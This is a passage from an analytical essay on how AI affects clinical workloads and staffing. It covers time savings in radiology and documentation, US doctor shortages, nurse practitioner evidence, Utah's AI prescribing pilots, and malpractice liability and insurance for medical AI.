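| Chest CT, Anzhen, second year | Time to draft a report | 28% shorter | Other scans, same radiologists |
| Chest CT, Changgung, first year | Time to draft a report | No clear change | Other scans, same radiologists |
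| Breast screening, two readers (Sweden) | Number of readings | 44% fewer | Randomly assigned women |
| Breast screening, two readers (Denmark) | Reading workload | 33.5% less | Same programme without AI |
| Mammograms, one reader | Time per case | No clear change | Same test without AI |
| Outpatient notes, five US institutions | Time in records per eight scheduled hours | 13.4 minutes less | Clinicians without scribes |
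| Emergency notes | Documentation time per patient | 28% less | Visits without the scribe |

The larger percentages in the table apply to a narrow task, and most are smaller as a share of the whole job. Liu and colleagues calculate that a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would save two hours at Anzhen's rate, but this holds only if all 50 are chest scans. Chest scans made up 46 per cent of Anzhen's reports in the data after AI arrived, so the saving is about an hour, and average drafting time for all CT reports falls by 15 per cent. For a radiologist who spends half the day reading, that is about 7 per cent of working time.

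Clinicians can type while talking with patients, as in the veterans' clinics, so less typing may not mean a shorter visit. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* tested scribes in simulated primary care consultations. The share of the consultation spent on documentation fell from 36 to 11 per cent, but the consultations were not significantly shorter.

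The time saved also comes in pieces too small to use. Emergency doctors save just over a minute per patient, and a clinic that saves two and a half minutes on each half-hour appointment can't fit another appointment into that time. To see more patients, the clinic has to shorten its appointments, but clinicians may prefer to spend the saved time with the patients they already have.

Reducing clinicians' unpaid evening work doesn't reduce the number of clinicians a clinic needs. If a doctor works eight scheduled hours and then writes notes at home, software that eliminates the work at home doesn't change how many doctors the clinic needs for the same appointments. In the formula, this saving counts towards *m* only if the hours per worker included the evening hours. Otherwise, it affects staffing by reducing resignations, which increases the supply of clinicians instead of reducing demand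 for them.

Measured savings can grow as well as shrink. Anzhen's saving was 8 per cent in the first year and nearly four times that in the second, so a study that ended after twelve months would have underestimated it. The software in these studies is also old by 2026 standards. Anzhen installed its system in 2019, and MASAI began in 2021. Current models can draft a whole report instead of describing one kind of nodule, so a forecast for the 2030s should test higher values of *r* than those in the table. If a hospital lets AI clear normal scans without a radiologist reading them, *r* for those scans approaches one, but none of these studies measured that arrangement.

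## Licences and scope of practice: who is allowed to do the work

Studies of AI in hospitals and clinics have mostly measured software that works alongside a clinician, partly because the law rarely allows it to work alone. Licensing laws reserve some tasks for licence holders, which limits the handover share (*a*) however good the software becomes. They also limit the number of licence holders, so when AI frees some of a clinician's time, patients are often already waiting. Reserving tasks slows the spread of AI, but the scarcity of clinicians gives patients, insurers and politicians a reason to accept it.

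### Why the United States is short of doctors

An American doctor needs a place at a medical school and then a *residency*, three or more years of supervised hospital training. Both are scarce. According to *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026), the population grew by 50 per cent between 1980 and 2025 and the number of people over 64 by 140 per cent, but first-year places at schools that award the Doctor of Medicine degree grew by only 34 per cent. Places per person fell by about 11 per cent, and places per older person by about 44 per cent. There were 2.3 applicants for every place in 2025, so a lack of interest is unlikely to explain the fall.

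These figures overstate how limited the supply of new doctors is, because doctors also come from other schools. The number of osteopathic schools, which award a different but equivalent medical degree, has more than doubled since 2002, and many foreign graduates also train in the United States. Even so, the country has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

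Part of the shortage goes back to an earlier workforce forecast. In 1981 a committee advising Congress predicted that the country would have 145,000 too many doctors by 2000, and Congress ended its subsidies to medical schools. Enrolment then barely changed until the mid-2000s, by which time a successor committee was predicting a shortage of 85,000. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could have contributed to a shortage in the same way.

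The number of residency places depends on federal money and doctors' approval. In 2020 Medicare paid hospitals an average of about $170,000 for each resident who qualified for its subsidy. But in 1998 Medicare capped the number who qualify at each hospital's 1996 level, so most places added since then bring in no extra subsidy. A hospital that wants to train more residents in a specialty also needs permission from that specialty's review committee, which consists mainly of doctors.

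Because of these limits, the hours AI frees may go first to unserved patients. Gottlieb and Nicholson cite a forecast by the Association of American Medical Colleges that the country could be up to 124,000 doctors short in 2034. At 2.7 per 1,000 people, the United States has roughly 920,000 practising doctors. If that number stayed the same and the whole shortage were real, AI would have to save about 12 per cent of doctors' hours before the country needed fewer doctors than it has. AI scribes save about 3 per cent of scheduled time, and the chest-scan software in Beijing saved perhaps 7 per cent of a radiologist's day.

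The shortage may be smaller than that, since medical schools have an interest in predicting one. The evidence from waiting times is mixed. In 15 large American cities, the average wait for an appointment rose from 21 days in 2004 to 31 in 2025. But the wait for a family doctor was 20.3 days in 2009, 20.6 in 2022 and still only 23.5 in 2025. Most of the recent increase came from specialists, and in Boston the average wait for a dermatologist is more than 80 days. A forecaster should therefore estimate the backlog for each specialty, because the national figure could hide a specialty with no backlog.

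If AI reduced the need for radiologists, hospitals could still fill every training place, because there are more applicants than places. Pay and the number of applicants would probably fall well before the number of radiologists did.

### What happened when nurse practitioners could practise alone

Since 1984, lawmakers in 27 states have allowed nurse practitioners, a cheaper substitute for doctors, to practise independently. Nurse practitioners need two more years of training than registered nurses and earn about $129,000 a year on average, less than half of what primary care doctors earn. Because the states changed their laws in different years, economists can compare states that had changed their laws with those that had not.

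*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing, 2016) used insurance claims to estimate that strict limits on what nurse practitioners may do raised the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up they can easily do, by between 3 and 16 per cent. The study found no sign that the limits made care safer, judging by infant deaths and the price of malpractice insurance. Removing restrictions that add 16 per cent would lower the price by about 14 per cent. With a demand elasticity of 0.2, this would increase visits by only about 3 per cent.

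In *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that people had routine check-ups more often in states that let nurse practitioners practise independently. Patients with conditions that good primary care can control also went to emergency departments less often. Traczynski and Udalova attribute these changes to less paperwork for doctors and nurses and easier access for patients. Easier access can therefore change how people use care even when the fee barely changes, and fewer emergency visits mean less work for other clinicians.

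*Just what the nurse practitioner ordered* (Alexander and Schnell, 2019) compares states between 1990 and 2014 according to whether nurse practitioners could prescribe without a doctor. In states that allowed it, people reported better mental health and fewer died from causes related to mental illness, including suicide. The gains were concentrated in areas with few psychiatrists. States that loosen their rules may differ from the rest in other ways, but a general difference between states would not easily explain this pattern. In this case, nurse practitioners substituting for doctors seem to have reached people who had been going without care.

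The least favourable evidence on unsupervised nurse practitioners comes from emergency departments. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) covers 44 departments run by the Veterans Health Administration, which lets nurse practitioners treat patients without supervision. Whether patients saw a nurse practitioner or a doctor depended partly on who was on duty, so the two groups of patients were similar. Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 per cent longer and had 20 per cent more preventable hospital admissions in the following month. Their care cost about 7 per cent more, or $66 per patient, even though nurse practitioners are paid less than doctors. However, individuals differed so much that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen doctor 38 per cent of the time.

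This result does not contradict the finding on well-child visits. Extra training probably matters more for emergency patients, because they are sicker and their problems are less predictable. The result also means that the price of AI software is a poor measure of what it costs to use. Software that reads a scan for a dollar but leads to more biopsies of healthy patients could increase both spending and clinical work.

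Nurse practitioners provide a growing share of care, but there is little sign that they have reduced the number of doctors. Gottlieb and Nicholson report that employment of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and similar professionals has grown nearly three times as fast as employment of doctors. Kleiner and colleagues found that doctors' wages were lower where nurse practitioners had more independence. After adjusting for training and working hours, primary care doctors, who face the most direct competition, earn slightly less than lawyers, while other doctors earn substantially more. Competition seems to have affected doctors' pay more than their numbers, as expected in a profession with limited entry and rising demand.

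Gottlieb and Nicholson also estimate how easily nurse practitioners and doctors can replace each other. Areas with more college graduates attract more doctors, which makes nurse practitioners relatively scarcer and better paid. From this pattern they infer an *elasticity of substitution* of about 2, meaning that if nurse practitioners' pay falls by 1 per cent relative to doctors' pay, employers use about 2 per cent more of them relative to doctors. The estimate assumes that patients' preference for doctors is no stronger in educated areas, which is doubtful because wealthier patients may prefer them.

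The experience of nurse anaesthetists (nurses with advanced training who give anaesthetics) suggests that the boundary between professions can keep moving after the law changes. In 2005 they mainly treated low-risk patients, but by 2021 they no longer did. AI may progress similarly, from repeat prescriptions and acne to harder cases, as regulators and patients get used to it.

AI differs from nurse practitioners mainly in that its working hours are not limited. The health system in the earlier example has 100 clinicians and a backlog that would occupy another 15. If it hires 10 nurse practitioners who work as fast as its existing clinicians, the backlog shrinks to five clinicians' worth of care and everybody still has enough work. Software that can do the same work can clear the whole backlog in its first month and then start on patients whom the existing clinicians would have seen. Nurse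 practitioners also become more expensive when many employers want them, which slows substitution, whereas another copy of a program costs very little. The effect of nurse practitioners on doctors' jobs is therefore probably a lower limit on the effect that autonomous AI could have by doing the same tasks.

In other respects, AI is a weaker substitute than a nurse practitioner. A nurse practitioner can do almost all of a routine visit, including the physical examination, and holds a licence that a state can take away. Software usually covers only part of the visit, and someone else has to answer for its mistakes.

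### Approving a product and permitting it to practise

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a medical device, and each state decides who may practise medicine. Software that replaces a clinician's judgement may need approval from both the FDA and the state.

The FDA has looser rules for software that leaves the decision to a clinician. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device. To qualify, it must advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for its advice, and it must not analyse medical images. A program that uses written notes to suggest diagnoses to a doctor might qualify, but one that reads X-rays or advises patients directly cannot.

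Software that does count as a device reaches the market in one of three ways. Most radiology software obtains clearance, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can use the *De Novo* route, and high-risk products need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. IDx-DR, the autonomous eye-screening system, took the De Novo route. Its maker tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, where it correctly identified 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 90 per cent of those without it. Later products can claim to be equivalent to one already on the market, so the first autonomous product for a task matters more than those that follow.

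Even an authorised product can't take over a task that another law reserves for a person. The federal Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram. American clinics usually have only one reader per mammogram, so they can't replace that reader with AI. If Congress removed the requirement, AI could save almost all of the time doctors spend reading normal mammograms, rather than almost none.

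Some hospital managers want that change. In April 2026 the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that it could replace "a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulation allowed, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). He expected major savings and said AI was now better than people at finding breast cancers, though the Swedish screening trial did not test AI alone. His remark is good evidence that at least one large employer sees the law, not the software, as the obstacle.

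State laws add further limits. Martin reports in *Licensure and Regulatory Implications in the Face of the AI Revolution* that at least 29 states and the District of Columbia had passed a law on AI in health care by August 2025. These laws mostly concern insurance claims, disclosure to patients and scope of practice, and they generally keep a person involved. In California, for example, insurers cannot leave a decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary to AI; a licensed doctor or other qualified professional must make it. For nurses who review claims there, the work of refusing treatment is therefore better protected from automation than the work of approving it.

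States disagree most openly about therapy. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, although therapists may still use it for administrative work. Nevada passed a similar restriction that year. Utah's 2025 law lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to AI and limit what they do with personal information. In the formula, the handover share for therapy itself is zero in Illinois and could be much higher in Utah. But a ban on selling AI therapy doesn't stop people from confiding in a general-purpose chatbot, so therapists in Illinois could still lose some clients to unlicensed chatbots.

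### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do work that the law reserves for doctors. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office can relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the aim as gathering evidence on whether the rule should change.

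The first medical pilot began taking patients in January 2026. Doctronic, a New York start-up, uses a chatbot to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written for a chronic condition. The pilot covers about 190 drugs, but not painkillers, injections or drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The chatbot checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it kept to the contract, according to Michelle Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

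Doctors' oversight decreases in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends the renewal itself and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. Before a group of drugs can move to the second phase, the company must complete 250 prescriptions in that group and get the office's approval.

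Early data from the first phase give a rare measured estimate of how much of a reserved task AI could take over. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and sent the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals, and in the rest they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. If the AI had acted alone, about 6 or 7 requests in every 100 would have been renewed without information that a doctor wanted. The AI was also too cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it passed on, or about 9 requests in every 100.

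If a doctor takes two minutes to handle a renewal, 1,000 requests take 2,000 minutes. In the third phase, the doctor would handle the 280 cases the AI passes on and check perhaps a tenth of the other 720. At two minutes each, this would take about 700 minutes, a saving of 65 per cent. But the cases the AI passes on are likely to be harder. If they took four minutes each, the total would be about 1,260 minutes and the saving 37 per cent. Either saving depends on regulators allowing the third phase, because in the first phase the doctor still looks at every request.

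Utah hasn't yet shown that the pilot frees any time. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic employs its own doctors for the review, so some of the work moves to the company from the patient's usual clinic. A forecaster who counted only the clinic's hours would overstate the time saved.

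In October 2026 Utah went beyond prescription renewals and let an AI start treatment. Nolla Health's app assesses adults with acne from photographs and their answers to set questions, then chooses from a list of approved creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them each day, and after that doctors check a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The pilot ends in October 2027. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

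Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's treatment recommendations, and hopes that it will free dermatologists to see patients with more serious conditions, such as those at risk of skin cancer. That is plausible where people wait months for a dermatologist. But mild acne may take up little of a dermatologist's day, and some of the app's users would never have seen one, so the app could save dermatologists little time even if it becomes popular.

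Utah says it has not licensed AI to practise medicine. Every prescription is issued under a doctor's name and licence, and the company must have malpractice cover or insure itself. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that the state has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both descriptions are partly right. The doctor remains legally responsible, but once doctors review only a sample of prescriptions, one doctor's licence can cover far more patients than that doctor could see.

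The state also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission, and whether software can prescribe at all under federal rules written for licensed practitioners. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought authorisation. The agency has signalled that it will largely leave such products alone, so the pilots can continue, but they have little protection if a later administration takes a stricter view.

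### Shortages against professional resistance

Whether other states follow Utah depends on whether doctors or those who pay for care have more influence over regulators. George Stigler argued in 1971 that large, stable professions with local markets tend to capture their own regulators, because customers are too scattered to resist. Gottlieb and Nicholson think this was a good description of American doctors before 1980 but is less accurate now. Medical spending has reached 18 per cent of national income, and the three largest private insurers, which cover 122 million people, have a strong interest in cheaper care. So do state governments, which pay much of the cost of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

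The Sheriff of Sodium's *Will AI Replace Doctors?* predicts that the doctor shortage will settle whether AI is allowed to do doctors' work. AI companies want doctors' professional fees, which the essay puts at about 1.5 per cent of the American economy, and they can ask how good a computer doctor has to be if the alternative is no doctor. Officials in Utah have used a milder version of this argument. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, cited efficient use of the health workforce as a reason for the renewal pilot in an interview with Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the state also chose its pilot with Legion Health, which renews drugs for depression and anxiety, because Utah has too few mental health professionals.

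Doctors' organisations have resisted. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned about only after it started. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a patient's health may have changed since the last one. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board to press for physician oversight. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes medical AI, says such opposition comes mainly from economic fears. Doctors do have an income to protect, but their argument deserves an answer on its merits, since doctors wanted more information on 9 per cent of the renewals that the AI recommended. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no such income to protect, also objected that human review would become occasional.

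The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that the board's role is advisory and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. But the profession did get the state to remove two drugs from Doctronic's list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and to consult a working group of the board on new proposals. Doctors in Utah could shape the pilot but not stop it, so they had less power over it than doctors have over nurse practitioners in the many states that still require supervision.

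Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a Cicero Institute template. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the product. A licence for AI would go much further than Utah's pilots, because it would be permanent and open to any company that met the standard. But licensing may spread slowly, judging by nurse practitioners, who after four decades still can't practise independently in 23 states.

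Laws are also likely to loosen first where clinicians are scarcest, because the argument from shortage is strongest there. AI is least likely to eliminate jobs in these places, since it mostly treats people who would otherwise have waited or gone without care. Early results from them could therefore make AI look harmless to employment, and would be a poor guide to the effect of the same law in a city with plenty of doctors.

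A forecaster should handle uncertainty about state and federal laws differently. When states decide, as they do for prescription renewals, some will allow AI and others won't, so a national forecast can use an average. If AI could take 80 per cent of the work where the law permits it, and states with 40 per cent of patients permit it by 2031, the national handover share is 0.32. The rule on mammograms is federal, so its repeal would apply everywhere. If repeal has a 40 per cent chance, the handover share for radiologists would be either near zero or near 0.8, and the forecaster should calculate both instead of averaging them.

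## Liability and payment: who answers for errors and who gets paid

Even where the law lets AI work without a doctor, a hospital may keep the doctor because of what a mistake could cost. The handover share (*a*) therefore depends on whom patients can sue and whether those who carry that risk also gain when AI takes over the work.

### Whom the patient can sue

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient has to show that the doctor fell short of the *standard of care*, roughly what a competent doctor would have done at the time. With assistive AI, the doctor who signs the report is the obvious person to sue, even if the software suggested the mistake. The hospital may be liable too. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) adds that a patient can sue the maker for designing or testing the software carelessly,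 for instance by testing it on the same data that trained it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* explains that when AI works alone, there may be no doctor to blame, which leaves the maker and the institution that used the software.

If doctors are liable for AI's errors, they have reason to check its work thoroughly or avoid using it, because they get little of the money it saves the hospital. If the hospital is liable, it also keeps the savings and can weigh them against the liability. If the AI's maker is liable, the hospital has no legal reason to limit its use of AI, but the maker has reason to charge more and to exclude difficult patients.

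Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models an online clinic that splits the cost of errors with its doctors. The doctors can confirm AI's diagnosis in 5 minutes and be wrong 10 per cent of the time, or make their own in 10 minutes and be wrong 5 per cent of the time. An error costs 2,000, so using AI adds an expected loss of 100 per patient. The doctors value the effort saved at 60, so they use AI only if they bear no more than 60 per cent of the loss. If an error costs 4,000, the limit falls to 30 per cent.

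With 50 patients an hour, the clinic needs at least five doctors if they confirm AI's diagnoses and at least nine if they make their own. Changing the contract could nearly double the number of doctors needed, with the same software and patients. Xiao chose the numbers to illustrate the model, which assumes that a doctor working alone is more accurate than AI. If AI is more accurate, fear of liability would push doctors towards using it.

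### What an error costs

Suppose a radiologist's time to read an X-ray costs $12 and AI software costs $2, so AI saves $10 per read. Suppose also that one read in 100,000 leads to a payout, whether AI or a radiologist does the reading, and that the average payout is $400,000. Errors would cost an average of $4 per read. An insurer that adds 25% for its own costs and profit would charge $5 per read for either, so the hospital would keep the full $10 saving. The saving would disappear only if AI caused payouts three times as often as radiologists, because its premium would rise by $10, from $5 to $15.

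Suppose the insurer covers only reads that a doctor has signed. A hospital that uses AI alone for 20,000 X-rays a year saves $200,000 on reading and $100,000 on premiums, and pays patients an average of $80,000, so it still comes out $220,000 ahead each year. But a faulty software update can repeat a mistake in many patients, while a radiologist's mistake usually harms one. Ten payouts would cost $4 million, more than 13 years of the combined savings. A large hospital chain might accept that risk, but a small clinic probably couldn't, so the handover share for autonomous AI may stay near zero in small practices even where the average saving is large.

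### What insurers exclude

American malpractice contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed doctor has reviewed, according to Works in Progress, and the insurer Berkley has a clause called the "Absolute AI Exclusion". Diagnostic errors already account for about a third of malpractice payouts, and insurers fear the kind of repeated mistake described in the example above. These clauses are fairly new, as insurers had not yet revised malpractice policies for AI in December 2023, according to Covington's *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns for Healthcare Providers* (2023).

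Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics (2025) that the company had no AI exclusion and would still defend a doctor if AI played a part in a claim. She said some other insurers were selling extra cover to practices that rely heavily on AI.

Many reports of AI exclusions concern general liability insurance, which covers ordinary business risks such as a visitor slipping on a wet floor. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* (LaPorte, 2026) reports that by July, insurers in all 50 states had approval to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Because malpractice insurance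 is separate, these approvals are weak evidence of how doctors' malpractice policies treat AI.

*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a clause that excludes any claim "in any way involving" generative AI. If malpractice insurers copy this wording, a doctor who let an AI scribe write the notes might have no cover for a mistake made during the visit. That would discourage the use of even assistive AI, which the narrower clauses do not affect.

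### An eye test whose maker accepts the risk

Digital Diagnostics, which makes the autonomous eye-screening system IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms", according to its *Company Overview*. The company carries product liability insurance and reimburses a clinic for harm from a wrong result if the clinic used the system within the limits on its FDA label. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the arrangement as exceptional and reports the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using the system. With that many customers, the company can spread the cost of a rare payout more widely than a single clinic could.

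Even so, few American patients get the test. Between 2019 and 2023, 4.2 per cent of diabetic patients in a national records database had their eyes photographed for retinopathy, and AI screened 2.2 per cent of those, according to Optometry Today's *Slow uptake of AI systems for identification of diabetic eye disease* (2024). The 2.2 per cent comes from 3,440 billings for autonomous AI in 154,136 imaging visits, according to Glance's *Clinicians are under-utilizing this AI-based DR screening system* (2025). The handover share was therefore about 0.02, even though the FDA has authorised AI for this task, Medicare pays for it, and one of the products comes with a guarantee against lawsuits. The share may have risen since 2023.

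The gap is partly financial. The national fee for the AI test was $40.28 in 2023, compared with $29.14 for a doctor's reading of the same photographs. But a family practice with 300 diabetic patients would earn only about $12,000 a year from the test, before paying for the camera, the software, the connection to its records system and the staff.

In clinics that use the system, it changes which patients eye specialists see more than it changes how many they see. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105 clinic days at an eye hospital in Bangladesh to use the AI or not. Abramoff founded the company that makes the AI. On AI days, 331 of the 494 eligible patients got a clear result and went home without seeing a specialist. The clinic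 completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour on those days, compared with 1.14 on other days, an increase of 40 per cent.

The specialists themselves saw about 1.12 diabetic patients an hour on both kinds of day. Other diabetic patients filled the appointments the AI freed, and the patients it referred to the specialists had more complex conditions than the usual mix. The AI replaced 331 consultations but saved no specialist hours, because the hospital had far more patients than it could treat. In a town with enough eye specialists, the same software could have left gaps in their schedules.

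AI screening can also send specialists more patients, because people who get a result on the spot are more likely to attend the follow-up appointment. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening. The studies differed widely, and several also phoned or texted patients, which probably helped. A randomised trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of faster results by using AI to assess everyone. About 52 per cent of patients attended if they got the result immediately, compared with 40 per cent if they got it several days later, which gave specialists 30 per cent more visits from the same number of referrals.

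The effect on caseload is different where doctors previously referred every diabetic patient. In an American trial with young people, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, 16 of the 25 patients with a positive AI result saw a specialist. In the comparison group, clinicians referred all 83 patients and 18 went, none of whom had the disease. The two groups were about the same size, so specialists had almost as many visits from the AI group, but those visits were from the patients most likely to need them.

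### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Radiologists usually work with AI whose makers offer no such guarantee, and disagreeing with it may be legally risky. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, and half did when AI had also missed the bleeding. Nearly three quarters did when AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed.

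Information about the software's errors helped the defence. When the AI had also missed the bleeding and participants learned how often scans it cleared turn out to be abnormal, only a third sided with the patient. The researchers suspect that people otherwise assume AI is almost perfect.

A second experiment by the same team, with 282 participants, tested whether a different routine would protect the radiologist from blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75 per cent blamed a radiologist who read the scan once, after AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing AI's result. But reading twice takes longer. If the first reading takes 10 minutes and the second takes 2, a scan that used to take 10 minutes now takes 12, and the time saving (*r*) is −0.2.

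Radiologists can also protect themselves by agreeing with AI when they doubt it. The patient then has further scans or a biopsy, which creates work for other clinicians. The participants in these experiments only read a short description, and most malpractice cases settle before trial. But lawyers settle according to what they think a jury would do, so the experiments are reasonable evidence about the pressure on radiologists, but not about the size of awards.

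### Why doctors might use AI and ignore it

AI's advice can be right or wrong and can recommend standard or unusual treatment, and the doctor can follow or reject it, which makes eight cases. Legal scholars cited by Saenz and colleagues expect liability in only two of them. In one, the doctor rejects correct advice to give standard treatment, and in the other, the doctor follows wrong advice to give an unusual one. On this view, a doctor who always gives the standard treatment avoids liability and has little reason to want AI that recommends anything else.

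Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model what a doctor does under these rules. Suppose a cancer patient can have a standard dose of a drug or a higher one, and AI picks the right dose 90 per cent of the time. If the doctor is already 95 per cent sure of the standard dose and AI recommends the higher one, the chance that the standard dose is right falls to 68 per cent. The doctor should still give the standard dose, so AI can't change the decision. But if an insurer pays a fee each time the software is used, the doctor has a reason to run it and ignore the result.

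AI is more useful when the doctor is only 60 per cent sure that the standard dose is right. If AI then recommends the higher dose, that chance falls to 14 per cent, and the doctor should switch. But switching means departing from the standard of care and risking a lawsuit, which the doctor can avoid by giving the standard dose without consulting AI. In the model, doctors therefore tend to use AI too much in easy cases and too little in some uncertain ones.

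More accurate AI can lead some doctors to use it less. Suppose a doctor is confident that an unusual treatment is right. The more accurate the AI is, the more likely it is to have recommended the standard treatment in cases where the unusual one harms the patient, and the patient's lawyer can use that record in court. Dai and Singh's model is theoretical and uses no data on real doctors, but it is a good reason not to treat the number of doctors who use AI as a measure of *a*, because a doctor can run the software for the fee and then decide alone, without handing over any work.

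### When not using AI becomes the risk

The standard of care changes with practice. The American Diabetes Association's standards recognised autonomous eye screening in 2020. If courts came to treat an AI's recommendation as the standard of care, a doctor would be liable for any harm caused by rejecting it but not for harm caused by following it, even if it was wrong. Dai and Singh find that neither this rule nor the present one is better in every case, because each leads doctors to overuse AI for some patients and underuse it for others.

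The effect on employment depends on what the new standard requires. If it requires hospitals to run AI alongside a radiologist, every scan still needs a radiologist, and the hours may even rise. If it requires them to let AI read alone because a human check makes the result worse, as Emanuel expects for much cognitive work, hospitals would start to face liability for keeping the radiologist. In the jury experiments, people already blame radiologists more for overruling AI than for working without it, which suggests that the first kind of standard is closer.

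American law had not made either change by 2026. According to the managed-care journal AJMC (2026), doctors are responsible for malpractice whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute makes the AI's maker share responsibility whenever AI influences care. The states have mostly regulated what AI may do, and some also restrict what companies may call it. Oregon, for example, bars AI from using protected titles such as "nurse". Who pays for errors will therefore depend largely on future court cases, which take years.

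The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI, as a product. A patient harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence, and a court can presume the defect if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. The maker also remains responsible for defects introduced by its own updates. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will reach hospitals gradually.

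Doctors in Europe are still liable for their own negligence under national law, and EU law does not adjust liability to how autonomously a device works, as *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* points out. The directive gives European hospitals something like the protection that Digital Diagnostics offers by contract. American clinics rarely use that company's test, so protection from lawsuits alone may not raise the handover share much.

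### Paying for the use of AI

Medicare's payments for computer-aided mammography show the danger of paying for the use of software regardless of results. From 2001 to 2018 it paid about $7 extra for each screening mammogram read with the software, or $35,000 a year for a radiologist who read 5,000. Doctors came to use the software on most mammograms, although it led to more biopsies without finding more cancers. Reviews of other studies also found about 10 per cent more recalls with the software, while adding a second human reader detected more cancers with slightly fewer recalls. Radiologists still read every film, and clinicians had to do the extra biopsies, so the payment added clinical work.

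Current fees also favour AI that adds a service over AI that saves a doctor's time. Only two of the newer AI applications in radiology have a permanent American billing code, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology dominates FDA-cleared AI, but reimbursement lags far behind*. One estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, and the other measures the plaque in them. In 2026, Medicare pays more than $1,000 for the plaque analysis in a doctor's office and $950.50 in a hospital, according to AuntMinnie's *CMS finalizes Medicare reimbursement for Caristo's coronary plaque analysis*.

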